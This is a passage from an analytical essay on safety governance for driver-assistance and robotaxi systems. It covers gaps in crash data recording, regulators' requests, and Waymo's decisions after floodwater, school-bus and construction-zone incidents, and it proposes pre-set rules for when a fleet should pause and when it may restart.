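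Records from inside the car can be missing too. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise computer saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested a loss of power as the cause, but the hazard lights were still flashing afterwards. In Philadelphia, the computer saved only two seconds of data from before the impact. Those data show that the software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but not whether the warning sounded. Nobody can use real crashes to judge an alert unless the car records whether the driver got it.

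The European Union has required new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash, starting with new models in 2022. The NTSB asked for American rules on automation data in 2017, but NHTSA dropped a planned step towards them in 2025. The NTSB also wants new partially automated cars to notify their makers automatically of any reportable crash. Such a notice needs to include little more than the time, the place, whether the airbags deployed and whether the automation was on, which should ease any reasonable concerns drivers have about privacy.

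### Decide in advance when to stop

Investigations are slow. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. Meanwhile, people who have schedules to meet and believe their fix works will have to decide whether the cars keep running.

Waymo has sometimes been quick to restrict driving after a failure. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted driving that same day at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. Waymo was right to act after one event, because it showed that the car would drive into a danger it had already detected.

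Waymo decided differently about school buses. Austin's school district asked it to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether it had done so. Waymo refused the district's request, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), which also reports that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. In Waymo's defence, human drivers would have made many of those trips instead, and some of them also pass school buses illegally. But Waymo could still have avoided streets with bus stops at those hours without giving up much.

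Operators need a rule for restarting as well as for stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six occasions in April when Waymos drove past closure signs into motorway construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted motorway driving until it had put new measures in place. On 18 May seven cars entered a construction zone near San Francisco, and Waymo restricted motorway driving again. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed motorway driving nine days later. After three more cars entered a closed section, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from motorways in November. Waymo stopped promptly each time but resumed too early. If its cars had been entering one closure in 200, it would have needed about 600 encounters without an entry to show an improvement, some of them on a track or with an operator aboard.

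Rules for a robotaxi company, written before release, might look like this:

- **One event is enough** if a car drives into a danger it has detected, or if a safeguard fails in a way the safety case had ruled out. The company restricts the cars in those conditions the same day.
- **A count triggers a pause** for rarer judgement errors. After a school-bus fix that should cut violations from 1 in 10,000 encounters to 1 in 100,000, the cars stay away from school buses if there are two violations within 30,000 encounters. If the fix did nothing, this rule has an 80 percent chance of catching it. If the fix works as promised, the chance of a needless pause is under 4 percent.
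- **Missing records count as a failure.** If more than a few percent of cars stop delivering complete data, the fleet stops growing until they do.
- **A restart needs its own evidence**, with the number of clean encounters fixed before anyone has seen the results. Someone outside the team that built the fix decides whether the company has met it.

The pause should be as narrow as the problem allows. By Waymo's own figures, replacing its entire fleet with average human drivers for a week would lead to up to 12 more injury crashes. Keeping the cars away from bus stops at 8 in the morning, instead of pausing the whole fleet, would avoid most of those extra crashes. The whole fleet should stop if the fault could appear anywhere, such as a failure to recognise pedestrians, because no part of the service would be safe to continue.
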